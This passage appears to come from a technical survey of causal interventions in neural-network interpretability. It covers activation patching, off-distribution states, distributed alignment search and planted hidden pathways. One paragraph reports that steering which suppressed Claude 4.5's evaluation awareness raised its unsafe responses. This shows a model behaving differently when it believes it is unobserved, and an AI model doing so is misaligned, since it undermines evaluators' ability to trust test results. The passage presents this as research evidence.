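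Gong and colleagues propose a search that takes less compute and starts from components already known to matter. It measures each candidate's effect in the intact model and again with the known set removed, then ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. The compute needed rises only in proportion to the number of candidates, and the change in effect includes a candidate's interactions with every subset of the known set. On the IOI task, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, which is no better than chance.

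The method does not solve overdetermination, because someone must first know what to remove. In the toy network above, neither $P$ nor $B$ would have entered the known set. The results beyond IOI are also weaker. In eight other models, adding the heads it found to an incomplete circuit always worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the next heads of the same type in only five.

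Denoising is another partial remedy, because it detects either part of an OR network. For small groups, a complete search is possible, since a group of ten neurons has only 1,024 subsets. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected neuron groups in three families of language models.

### Rival mechanisms that fit every single patch

Single patches have a further limitation, which remains even if a researcher tries every possible replacement value at every site. Suppose that component $A$ feeds component $B$, that $B$ copies $A$, and that both equal 1 on the clean prompt. One hypothesis is that the output equals $B$. A rival hypothesis is

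$$y = b + (a-1)(b-a),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two components' values.

| Experiment | $a$ | $b$ | Output if $y = b$ | Output under the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set $A$ to 0, let $B$ recompute | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set $B$ to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set $A$ to 0 and hold $B$ at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On these four states the rival is the AND network. Patching $A$ always changes $B$ too, so no single patch can distinguish the AND network from a network in which $B$ alone determines the output. Only the last experiment, which sets both components, distinguishes the two.

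Kadu and colleagues generalise this. If the connection is affine, so that $b = ma + c$, patching $A$ alone reaches only states on that line. Patching $B$ alone leaves $A$ at its clean value $a_0$, so it reaches only states on the line $a = a_0$. The term

$$g = (a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

is zero on both lines. Adding any multiple of $g$ to a hypothesis therefore leaves all its predictions for single patches unchanged.

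How much this hides depends on which hypotheses the researcher considers. Suppose they are all the polynomials in $a$ and $b$ of degree three or less. Such a polynomial has ten coefficients, for $1, a, b, a^2, ab, b^2, a^3, a^2b, ab^2$ and $b^3$. Along each line it is a cubic in one variable, which has four coefficients. The two cubics must have the same value at the clean state, where the lines meet, so single patches determine only $4 + 4 - 1 = 7$ of the ten dimensions. The other three are spanned by $g$, $ag$ and $bg$.

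With $k$ components there are $\binom{k+3}{3}$ coefficients and $k$ lines through the clean state. Single patches then determine $1 + 3k$ quantities.

| Components | Coefficients | Determined by single patches | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 3 (30.0%) |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 10 (50.0%) |
| 4 | 35 | 13 | 22 (62.9%) |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 40 (71.4%) |

These figures are shares of the possible hypotheses, not estimates of how often a real network contains a hidden interaction. They also depend on the connection being affine. Kadu and colleagues prove that single patches miss no polynomial term for an idealised connection that passes through a softmax, the function attention uses to turn scores into weights.

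In trained networks the states scatter around the lines, so single patches give weak evidence where the theory for affine connections predicts none. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, summarising each site with one number. In every run, single patches could in principle distinguish all the cubic hypotheses. But in 171 runs, the mean square of $g$ was more than ten times larger on states reached by patching both sites than on states reached by patching one. They chose this analysis after inspecting the data, and the runs share prompts, so the count is not an estimate of how often this happens in networks in general.

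### Testing whether an effect carries over

Researchers often measure a head's effect once and reuse the number when describing the rest of a circuit. This assumes that the effect stays the same when an earlier head changes. The IOI experiment by Kadu and colleagues, with its median deviation of 2.62%, was a direct test of the assumption, with an S-inhibition head as $A$ and a name mover as $B$. Let $Y(u,v)$ be the logit difference with $A$'s output set to $u$ and $B$'s set to $v$, and let 0 stand for a head's clean output. Their contrast is

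$$T = \big[Y(u,v) - Y(u,0)\big] - \big[Y(0,v) - Y(0,0)\big].$$

The first bracket is the name mover's effect after the S-inhibition head has changed, and the second is its effect with that head clean. If $T$ is zero, the name mover's effect is the same in both cases. Single patching gives both runs in the second bracket but neither in the first, because patching $A$ alone lets $B$ recompute.

The researchers ran the test on twelve pairs of heads and three prompts, with 256 combinations of replacement outputs for each. In the median run, the typical size of $T$ was 0.007 logits. Individual combinations deviated more, and the largest deviation in each run had a median of 17.4% of the name mover's typical effect. When they repeated the test on 24 new prompts, the results met both preregistered size limits in all eight sentence templates. One of those limits, 0.10 logits, was generous, since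 it was more than ten times the 0.007 logits found in the first test.

Single patches could not have produced the reassuring answer. Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic model to the single-patch data and used it to predict $T$. The model's typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for always predicting zero.

The comparison with heads outside the circuit was inconclusive because most of those heads' contrasts were too close to numerical rounding error to measure, so we don't know whether the IOI heads interact more than arbitrary pairs do. The test also covers only one type of connection in GPT-2 small. S-inhibition heads mainly influence what the name mover writes, and the test holds that output fixed, so the result supports reusing a name mover's effect only when its output is the same. Even this conclusion rests partly on outputs that lay beyond the values the two prompts produce,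 by up to half the distance between those values.

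## When an intervention forces a state the network never reaches

Setting activations to values that the prompts never produce is a problem for intervention experiments in general. A researcher can set an activation exactly as planned, with no confounding, and still learn only about a state the network never enters on its own. Such an intervention is called off-distribution, and the activations that ordinary inputs produce are called natural states. Epidemiologists have long argued about two similar problems: imprecisely defined treatments and combinations of conditions that never occur.

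### The effect of gaining 20 kilograms

In an example from *Causal Inference*, Zeus gains 20 kg between the ages of 35 and 40. He has a fatal heart attack at 49 if he gains the weight by exercising less, but not if he gains it by eating more. Exercise and diet also affect the heart by routes other than weight, so the question "What would happen if Zeus gained 20 kg?" has two answers. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and S. L. Taubman objected on these grounds to studies of how obesity affects mortality, because the researchers had not specified which ways of changing body weight they were comparing.

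Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replied that obesity has a well-defined effect however people become obese. On his account, $do(\text{obesity}=x)$ is a minimal intervention that leaves everything else intact, including the processes that respond to obesity. No doctor can do this, so he imagines Nature doing it. He points out that we talk about the effect of tire pressure on a bumpy ride, although nobody can change the pressure without changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of gas. A drawback of this approach, according to Ghassami and Shpitser, is that structural equations support every intervention equally well, so they don't separate the well-defined ones from the ill-defined ones.

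A researcher who overwrites an activation can carry out the kind of intervention that Pearl leaves to Nature. But when the treatment is a concept, the intervention is ambiguous again, because many vectors might represent that concept and they can have different effects, just as diet and exercise do.

The other problem, combinations that never occur, violates the positivity assumption. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish deterministic from stochastic positivity. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* explains that the assumption can fail in two ways. A combination may be possible but missing from the data by chance, in which case more data can help. It may also be impossible, as a hysterectomy is for someone born without a uterus, in which case the effect is undefined for that group.

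The state that separated the two hidden units in the earlier toy network, $H_1 = +1$ and $H_2 = -1$, is impossible in this sense, yet the researcher could create it. A researcher with full access can always get an answer, even where an epidemiologist would have none. In a trained network that answer may be misleading, because training adjusted the later layers only on states that inputs produced.

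### Mixing two natural states

Copying a single value from one ordinary run into another can be enough to create an unnatural state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this with a disc. Suppose that a layer has two activations and that its natural states for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$. A patch takes the first coordinate from one natural state and the second from another. Mixing $(r, 0)$ with $(0, r)$ in this way gives $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

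$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}.$$

The new state is 41% farther from the center than the edge of the disc is, although each of its coordinates has an ordinary value. If both original states are drawn uniformly at random from the disc, only about 9% of the mixes land outside it.

Almost every other shape has the same problem. If every mix of natural states is also natural, then the natural states must include every combination $(t_1, \dots, t_d)$ of the values their coordinates take. We can build any such combination by starting from a natural state whose first coordinate is $t_1$, copying in $t_2$ from a natural state that has it, and so on, and each step produces another natural state. Among convex shapes, which have no dents or gaps, only a box with sides parallel to the axes includes every combination, which rules out balls, ellipsoids and tilted boxes.

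The more closely the coordinates are related, the more often mixing them produces a state the network never reaches. The two hidden units always have equal values, so any mix of two different states is unnatural. Changing the axes doesn't generally help. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions in activation space and swaps values along them instead of swapping single activations. Its swaps stay natural only if the values along those directions can occur in every combination.

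Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move activations in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations under two conditions.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features, and the researcher puts its imperfect reconstruction in place of the original.
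- DAS swaps part of an activation between runs, as described above.

Grant and colleagues compared the natural and altered activations using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the smallest average distance the points in one cloud must move to match another. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. The DAS and mean-difference methods usually produce the output their users predict, so getting that output doesn't show that the state was natural. But the distances don't show whether the displacement affected any conclusion, and Grant and colleagues do not claim that it invalidates the methods.

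Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations at every position, moves the network out of its natural states even more reliably. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability 1 over a model's random initial weights, no prompt produces exactly the steered activations. A model with a limited context window accepts a finite number of prompts, so they produce a finite set of points in a continuous space, and a shifted point almost never lands on one of them. The result is weak by itself, because even a shift of one billionth would almost surely miss those points.

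Their experiments give more information about how far steered activations are from natural ones. They used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token at each position in turn. In three small models, it recovered the prompts from natural activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they made it choose the nearest tokens anyway, it usually returned the original prompt. In one case, the steered model told someone who wanted to get ahead quickly not to hesitate to sabotage others. The recovered prompt was the same career question, and without steering it produced ordinary advice about goals and skills. The search covered only prompts of the same length, so a longer prompt might come closer to the steered activations.

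### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural states harmless if the later computation ignores it. Let $\psi$ be that computation and $X$ a set of states. The directions it ignores form the behavioral null-space:

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\,v : \psi(x+v) = \psi(x) \text{ for all } x \in X\,\}.$$

For a layer that just multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, these are the vectors with $Wv = 0$.

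A departure can also be harmless because it doesn't cross any boundary that affects the output. Suppose two activations $a$ and $b$ rise and fall together, with $(1, 1)$ on some inputs and $(3, 3)$ on others, and later layers use only the sign of $b$. Copying $b$ from the first kind of input to the second gives $(3, 1)$, which never occurs naturally. The output is the same as for $(3, 3)$ because $b$ is still positive. The experiment correctly shows that this change in $b$ makes no difference.

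Pernicious divergence changes the computation in a way that misleads the researcher. One kind activates a hidden pathway, a route through the network that natural inputs never activate. Grant and colleagues construct a network with four activations $x_1, \dots, x_4$ that feed three units:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5),$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\ x_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4).$$

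The network answers "class A" if the sum of the units is positive. Each class has two natural states. The average class A state minus the average class B state is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and mean-difference patching adds this vector to the class B states.

| State | $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
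| Natural A, case 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, case 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B, case 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patched B, case 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patched B, case 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to A, and the sums match those of the natural A states. In case 2 the patch works through $u_1$, which also detects one of the natural A states. In case 1 it works only through $u_3$, which is zero on every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the outputs would conclude that the added vector captures how the network recognises class A, but would be wrong in case 1.

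The other kind of pernicious divergence is a dormant change, which has no visible effect in the contexts tested but alters the output in others. Grant and colleagues add a class C to the same network, with score $u_3 + c - 1$, where $c$ depends on the context. When $c = 0$, the patched case 1 state still gives A. When $c = 0.9$, C scores $0.5 + 0.9 - 1 = 0.4$, more than the 0.25 that A and B each score, so the network outputs C. On natural inputs $u_3$ is zero, so with the same $c$ the score for C would be −0.1, too low for the network to output C. Testing only contexts with small $c$ would miss this side effect, and no researcher can test a language model in every context.

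Whether a departure does harm depends on what the researcher wants to claim. The patch in case 1 is good evidence that adding the vector makes the network answer A in the tested context, but it is poor evidence about how the network normally recognises A, and it doesn't show that the vector would have the same effect in other contexts. Even a change in the null-space can mislead a researcher studying an intermediate layer, because that layer may respond to the change before a later one cancels it.

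Cancellation can also make an irrelevant variable look decisive. In another of their constructions, the decision is the sign of

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4,$$

and $h_1$ equals $h_2$ on every natural input, so only $h_3$ and $h_4$ matter. Copying $h_2 = 3$ from another run into the state $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ changes $y$ from 1 to −1 and reverses the decision. This correctly shows that the network's arithmetic uses $h_2$, but it does not show that $h_2$ contributes to ordinary decisions. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in real models.

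### Staying close to natural states

The simplest precaution is to take replacement values from real runs. Causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, does this systematically. A hypothesis about a circuit implies that some inputs are interchangeable for a given component. For example, if an attention head only signals where the repeated name is, its output from any prompt with the repeat in the same place should work equally well. The researcher substitutes outputs from randomly chosen prompts of this kind and checks whether the network behaves as before.

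Each replacement is then natural, but different components receive values from different prompts, so the combination may be unnatural, like a point outside the disc. Grant and colleagues list causal scrubbing among the methods that deliberately create divergent states. If the behavior breaks down, either the hypothesis is wrong or the combination has disrupted the network. The researcher could avoid unnatural combinations by copying the whole residual stream, at every position, from one prompt. But the network would then be processing that prompt from that layer on, and the researcher would learn nothing about individual components.

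Another approach is to steer along the shape that the natural states form. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions like "What day is four days after Monday?" The average activations for the seven answers form a loop in the order of the week. Steering usually moves the activation in a straight line, which cuts across the inside of the loop. When they did this, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and in some of their tasks unrelated words became more likely near the midpoint than any single answer of the right kind. When they moved the activation along a curve fitted through the seven averages, probability passed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) likewise found that straight-line steering tends to push a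 model's predictions away from the intended distribution, while following the curve keeps them closer.

To fit such a curve, the researcher has to know how the concepts are arranged, which is easy for weekdays, months, letters and ages but not for most of what a language model represents. Points on the curve between two averages are only estimates of natural states. Restricting interventions to the curve also changes the question they answer. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* points out that when epidemiologists drop people for whom some treatment never occurs, their result applies only to the people who remain. A researcher who stays on the curve likewise learns how the network responds to changes that could occur naturally, but can't separate variables that always change together.

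A researcher can also allow departures from natural states and flag them. The software described in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) measures how far a patched activation lies from a cloud of natural ones, taking the cloud's shape into account. It labels a distant activation harmless if the effect on the output is small and pernicious if the effect is large. Effect size is a poor basis for these labels because a dormant change has a small effect until the context changes, and a correct hypothesis may predict a large effect. Grant and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which the researcher isolates the part of the change that points away from nearby natural states, adds only that part to many natural states, and checks whether the output ever changes. The result still depends on which states the researcher tries.

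Their main remedy builds naturalness into DAS. Standard DAS rewards a direction only if swapping along it produces the output that the hypothesis predicts, so it has no reason to avoid unnatural states. The counterfactual latent (CL) loss adds a penalty based on natural examples. If a swap should produce a state with the variables $u$ and $w$, the researcher collects natural activations from inputs that have those values and averages them to get $h_{CL}$. For an altered activation $\hat h$, training then minimises

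$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{CL} + \mathcal{L}_{DAS}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac12\|\hat h - h_{CL}\|^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, h_{CL}),$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small values of $\epsilon$ reduced the earth mover's distance without making the swaps less accurate. Grant and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial data with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. In these networks, a version of the loss that acts only on the meaningful dimensions reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. To test whether reducing the distance was useful, they trained the alignment on one group of classes and applied it to another. The CL loss did better than the standard objective, and across 30 training runs the distance explained 73% of the variation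 in accuracy on the new classes. This supports the idea that unnatural swaps generalise poorly, but the evidence comes from networks far simpler than a language model.

Computing the loss also requires natural examples of every combination it targets. The language-model dataset contained few, so Grant and colleagues generated new token sequences to supply them. That works when a combination is missing by chance, but if no input can produce it, the researcher has no examples to average and faces the epidemiologist's impossible case again.

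A state can be close to natural states, or even halfway between them, and still not behave like them. In their four-activation network, the average of the two natural A states is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$. All three units are zero there, so the network does not classify the average of class A as A. Projecting either patched B state onto the line between the natural A states, a correction that Grant and colleagues discuss, moves it to this same point. The projection removes the effect in case 1, which they take as confirmation that the effect came from the unnatural state, but it also removes the effect in case 2, where the patch worked through an ordinary unit.

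### When the unnatural state is the object of study

Researchers sometimes have good reason to put a network in a state it never reaches naturally. To check that the network ignores a direction, they have to change the activation along that direction, even if the activation never varies that way naturally. As with the two identical hidden units, an ideal intervention in Pearl's sense can reveal what each variable does even when the variables never change separately in normal operation.

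For a neural network, the result of such an intervention is always a fact about the function the weights compute. That may be enough if the researcher wants to know what the network could do. Anyone who downloads a model can steer it, so its behavior in steered states matters to whoever releases the weights. Mishra and colleagues argue that steering experiments do not establish what people can get a model to do through a chat window, and that evaluations should report steered and prompted behavior separately. Their theorem doesn't rule out a prompt producing the same text, though, because it concerns internal states, and two different states can lead to the same output.

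The distinction is harder to maintain when a researcher uses an unnatural state to learn about a natural one. In tests that Mishra and colleagues cite, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses, but steering that suppressed its awareness of being evaluated increased unsafe behavior, to 8% in one trial. The increase might reflect how the model behaves when it takes a situation to be real, which is what an evaluator wants to know, or it might come from the disturbance itself. Adding random vectors of the same size would show how much a disturbance increases unsafe behavior when it doesn't target awareness. More realistic test prompts that the model does not recognize as tests would address the evaluator's question without forcing any internal state.

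## Interventions that give the right answer through the wrong mechanism

Grant and colleagues hand-built the network in which a patch produced the right answer through a unit that natural inputs never activate. Nobody designs such routes into a language model, but distributed alignment search (DAS) might still find one, because it searches for any direction that changes the output as predicted.

### How DAS works

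DAS tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, which introduced the method, explains it with the same tiny network that served earlier as an example of an intervention. Its two inputs are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and it should answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2,$$

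and answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive. The hypothesis is that it stores the two inputs separately and then combines them.

1. The researcher picks a base input, say [0, 1], and a source input, [1, 1], and works out what the algorithm would answer on the base input if its first variable had the value from the source. Here the answer changes from "false" to "true".
2. The network processes both inputs, and the researcher swaps part of the hidden state. Copying only $h_1$ from the source gives the state (0.60, 0.94) and the output −0.26, which is "false". The hypothesis seems to fail, but only because each hidden value mixes the two inputs.
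3. The researcher therefore swaps along a direction instead. If $v$ is a vector of length 1, and $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations, the new activation is
$$h_b + (v^\top h_s - v^\top h_b)\,v.$$
This moves the base activation along $v$ until it is level with the source and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged.
4. DAS starts with a random $v$, measures how far the outputs are from the algorithm's answers over many pairs of inputs, and adjusts $v$ step by step to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay fixed. In this example the direction (0.94, 0.34) works, because an activation's position along it equals $x_1$. The swap now gives (0.60, 1.28) and the output 0.08, which is "true".
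5. The researcher reports the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer, called the interchange intervention accuracy, preferably on pairs that the search did not use.

For more complicated variables, DAS can learn several directions at once. In a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, it found directions for the two comparisons with up to 100% accuracy. None of the tested alignments with whole neurons exceeded 73%.

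The same paper also reports running DAS on an untrained network that solved this task no better than chance. The search failed with small hidden layers, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. With enough random structure to search, DAS can partly produce the predicted behavior in a network that has learned nothing.

### A direction that combines two unrelated ones

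*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how an intervention can give the right answer through the wrong mechanism, using only two activations. The first, $h_1$, is −1 in the base run and +1 in the source run, but later layers don't use it, so swapping it has no effect. The second, $h_2$, would change the output if its value changed, but it is 0 in every natural run, so swapping it has no effect either.

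Along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the base state (−1, 0) lies at $-1/\sqrt2$ and the source state (1, 0) lies at $+1/\sqrt2$. Swapping along this direction moves the base state by $\sqrt2$, which raises each activation by 1 and gives (0, 1). This change affects the network's output, even though the original difference between the two states does not.

For the answer to flip, a third activation must carry the real signal. In the toy network, an input $x$ produces the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and the output $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$ on natural inputs.

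| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Source | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Base, $h_1$ swapped | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Base, $h_2$ swapped | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Base, $h_3$ swapped | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Base, swapped along the diagonal of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The last two rows have the same output, so DAS's objective does not favor the direction that carries the signal over the diagonal. The diagonal is also the most effective mixture of the first two activations. A direction at an angle $\alpha$ to the $h_1$ axis moves $h_2$ by $2\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$, which is largest at 45°.

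A transformer's MLPs have plenty of room for such mixtures. Each MLP in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden values, which a matrix then maps to 768 numbers for the residual stream. Changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space therefore don't affect the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search the layer 8 MLP for a direction that encodes whether the indirect object is the first or second name, aiming to make the model choose the wrong name. This MLP lies between most of the S-inhibition heads and the name movers in the IOI circuit, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task. The table gives the average percentage by which each swap reduced the logit difference on sentences with new names and a new template. At 100%, the model no longer favors the right name.

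| What the researchers swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the ignored part | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(For the residual stream, "ignored" means that the three name movers cannot read it when they decide where to attend. Other heads can, so its effect is not exactly zero.)

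Most of the MLP direction's effect disappears when the part of it that has no effect downstream is removed, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly helps the model. The residual stream direction works with or without the part that has no effect downstream, and the S-inhibition heads write to that direction, as the known circuit predicts.

In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues used random weights to compute the MLP's response to the swap, and DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect. They conclude that such directions depend on where an MLP is rather than on what it has learned. They expect to find one in almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, because its hidden layer will nearly always contain a direction that can write the relevant signal and an ignored direction along which the two kinds of prompt differ.

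They found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL's recall of facts. A swap along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but not after they removed the ignored part of that direction. They also proved that such a swap has the same effect on the MLP's output for that prompt as a small edit to its weights. This helps explain why researchers can change a fact by editing a layer that does not seem to store it.

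### What the reply disputes

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them helped develop. They agree that directions like the one in layer 8 will be common, but they call this a fact about the geometry of the network's activations and reject the word "illusion".

One objection is that even $h_3$, which carries the real signal in the toy network, seems to fail the test that removes a direction's ignored part. The output does not change if $h_2$ falls by 1 while $h_3$ rises by 2, so part of the $h_3$ direction counts as ignored. Wu and colleagues calculate that only 20% of the effect remains without that part.

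This figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at less than unit length. If we rescale it to unit length, as a swap along a line requires, the whole effect returns. But the whole effect also returns for the misleading diagonal, because only one direction in this hidden layer affects the single output. We therefore can't tell from the toy network whether the test works in GPT-2, where an MLP has 768 outputs.

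A deeper objection is that the toy network has more than one correct description. Since

$$2h_2 = (h_1 + h_2) - (h_1 - h_2),$$

we can say that the network copies its input to two diagonals and that their contributions cancel. On this description, the swap changes one of two active signals and awakens nothing. Both descriptions give the same output for every possible setting of the activations, so no intervention can decide between them.

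Makelov and colleagues concede this and say that the true explanation is hard to define. They still consider cancellation unlikely in GPT-2, because strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly in one MLP after another. Their experiment with random weights supports this view, since a layer that has learned nothing cannot have learned to represent a signal twice and cancel it. They also assume that heads and MLPs are meaningful units. Without that assumption, one could mix activations from different components and redescribe the misleading direction as a meaningful one.

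The swap in layer 8 made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a fall in the model's probability for its answer from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because accuracy can miss a component that changes the answer only together with others. The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger, because that experiment trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction may do little more than make the model return the other answer.

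Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote both the DAS paper and the reply, joined Makelov, Lange and colleagues for the final version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024). That version says the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

The two sides still disagree mainly about what a successful swap is evidence for. Both can accept that moving an activation along this direction changes the answer. The claim that the model normally uses this direction to solve the task needs more evidence, and the results for layer 8 count against it.

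### A part that does more than the whole

Copying the entire activation is a simple check on a learned direction, because it involves no search. In the toy network, copying both $h_1$ and $h_2$ leaves the output unchanged, although a swap along their diagonal raises it by 2 and a swap along the other diagonal, $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, lowers it by 2. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole activation when the changes are small enough that curvature doesn't matter. A part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts move the output in the opposite direction.

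Interventions often give the right answer through the wrong mechanism. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction for the sentiment of a film review in the last state before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. Swapping in another review's value along that direction moved the answer three times as far as copying the entire state. The usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect, so it favors directions whose effect would be partly cancelled if the rest of the state were copied too. When they trained DAS to match the effect of changing the whole input instead, most of the excess disappeared.

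The direction in GPT-2's residual stream also exceeds the whole activation, at 140.7% versus 123.6%. Other evidence supports the direction, so the excess does not show that it is wrong, but the excess should not count in its favor either.

The check can also miss a wrong mechanism. If the researcher copies all three activations of the toy network, the output rises by 2, as it does with the misleading diagonal. The researcher would have reason to suspect the diagonal only after comparing it with $h_1$ and $h_2$ alone.

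### Planting pathways with a known effect

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows for certain which successful interventions worked through the normal mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by adding hidden pathways to existing models. They chose a direction $u$ in the input $x$ to a later MLP, found the highest value that any benchmark prompt produced along it, and set a threshold $b$ slightly above that value. They then added a unit that computes

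$$a(x) = \max(0,\ u^\top x - b).$$

The unit outputs zero on every benchmark prompt, so the model's answers stay the same. An intervention that pushes the state past the threshold switches the unit on.

Each modified model received 24 such units. Half of them responded to directions along which natural states vary a lot, so an exaggerated version of an ordinary change could activate them. The other half responded to directions with little natural variation. Liu and Chen connected the units to the rest of the model in four ways:

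| Type | Where the planted units send their signal | Does any single unit leave its natural range? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Directly towards an answer | Yes, the new units |
| Hijack | Into one existing neuron | Yes |
| Distributed | Into 64 existing neurons | Yes |
| In-range | Into 128 existing neurons, each capped at its natural limits | No, only the combination is unnatural |

The experiments used GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, the models chose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, the gender task, they chose between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". The interventions were all on the residual stream and included copying the whole activation, mean-difference patching and several forms of DAS.

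Liu and Chen checked how an intervention had worked by comparing its result with the planted pathways on and off. They counted it as a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the expected answer only with the pathways on. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including some on unmodified models, whose true mechanisms are unknown.

### Which tests detect the wrong mechanism

An obvious first test for wrong-mechanism successes is to measure how far the patched activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen scored each test by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine success. A perfect test scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

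On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance from the local shape of the natural activations both scored worse than chance in every model, between 0.21 and 0.46. The wrong-mechanism successes therefore tended to lie closer to natural states than the genuine ones did, probably because a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the answer through a planted pathway, whereas the normal mechanism often needs a larger one. Reversing the scores would not give a reliable test, because the same distances were close to chance on the verb task in both Pythia models.

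Other tests at the patched site gave inconsistent results. A distance that accounts for how much natural states vary in each direction scored between 0.32 and 0.73 on the gender task. The test that Grant and colleagues proposed, which adds only the unnatural part of a change to other natural states, scored between 0.23 and 0.87 across the two tasks.

Liu and Chen therefore looked at what happens after the patched site. Their test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), works as follows:

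1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the normal range of every later MLP neuron at the last token, separately for each answer.
2. Carry out the intervention and note the model's answer and its margin, which is the size of the logit difference in favor of that answer.
3. Repeat the intervention, but force every later neuron back into the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer.
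4. Divide the margin lost in step 3 by the typical margin on natural prompts, counting any gain as zero.

If an intervention gives a margin of 5, forcing the neurons back reduces it to 1, and the typical margin is 4, then HPC is (5 − 1)/4 = 1. A harmless departure from natural states changes nothing downstream, so it scores 0. In Grant and colleagues' four-activation network, the test would force $u_3$ back to zero, which would remove the patch's whole effect because the patch worked through $u_3$.

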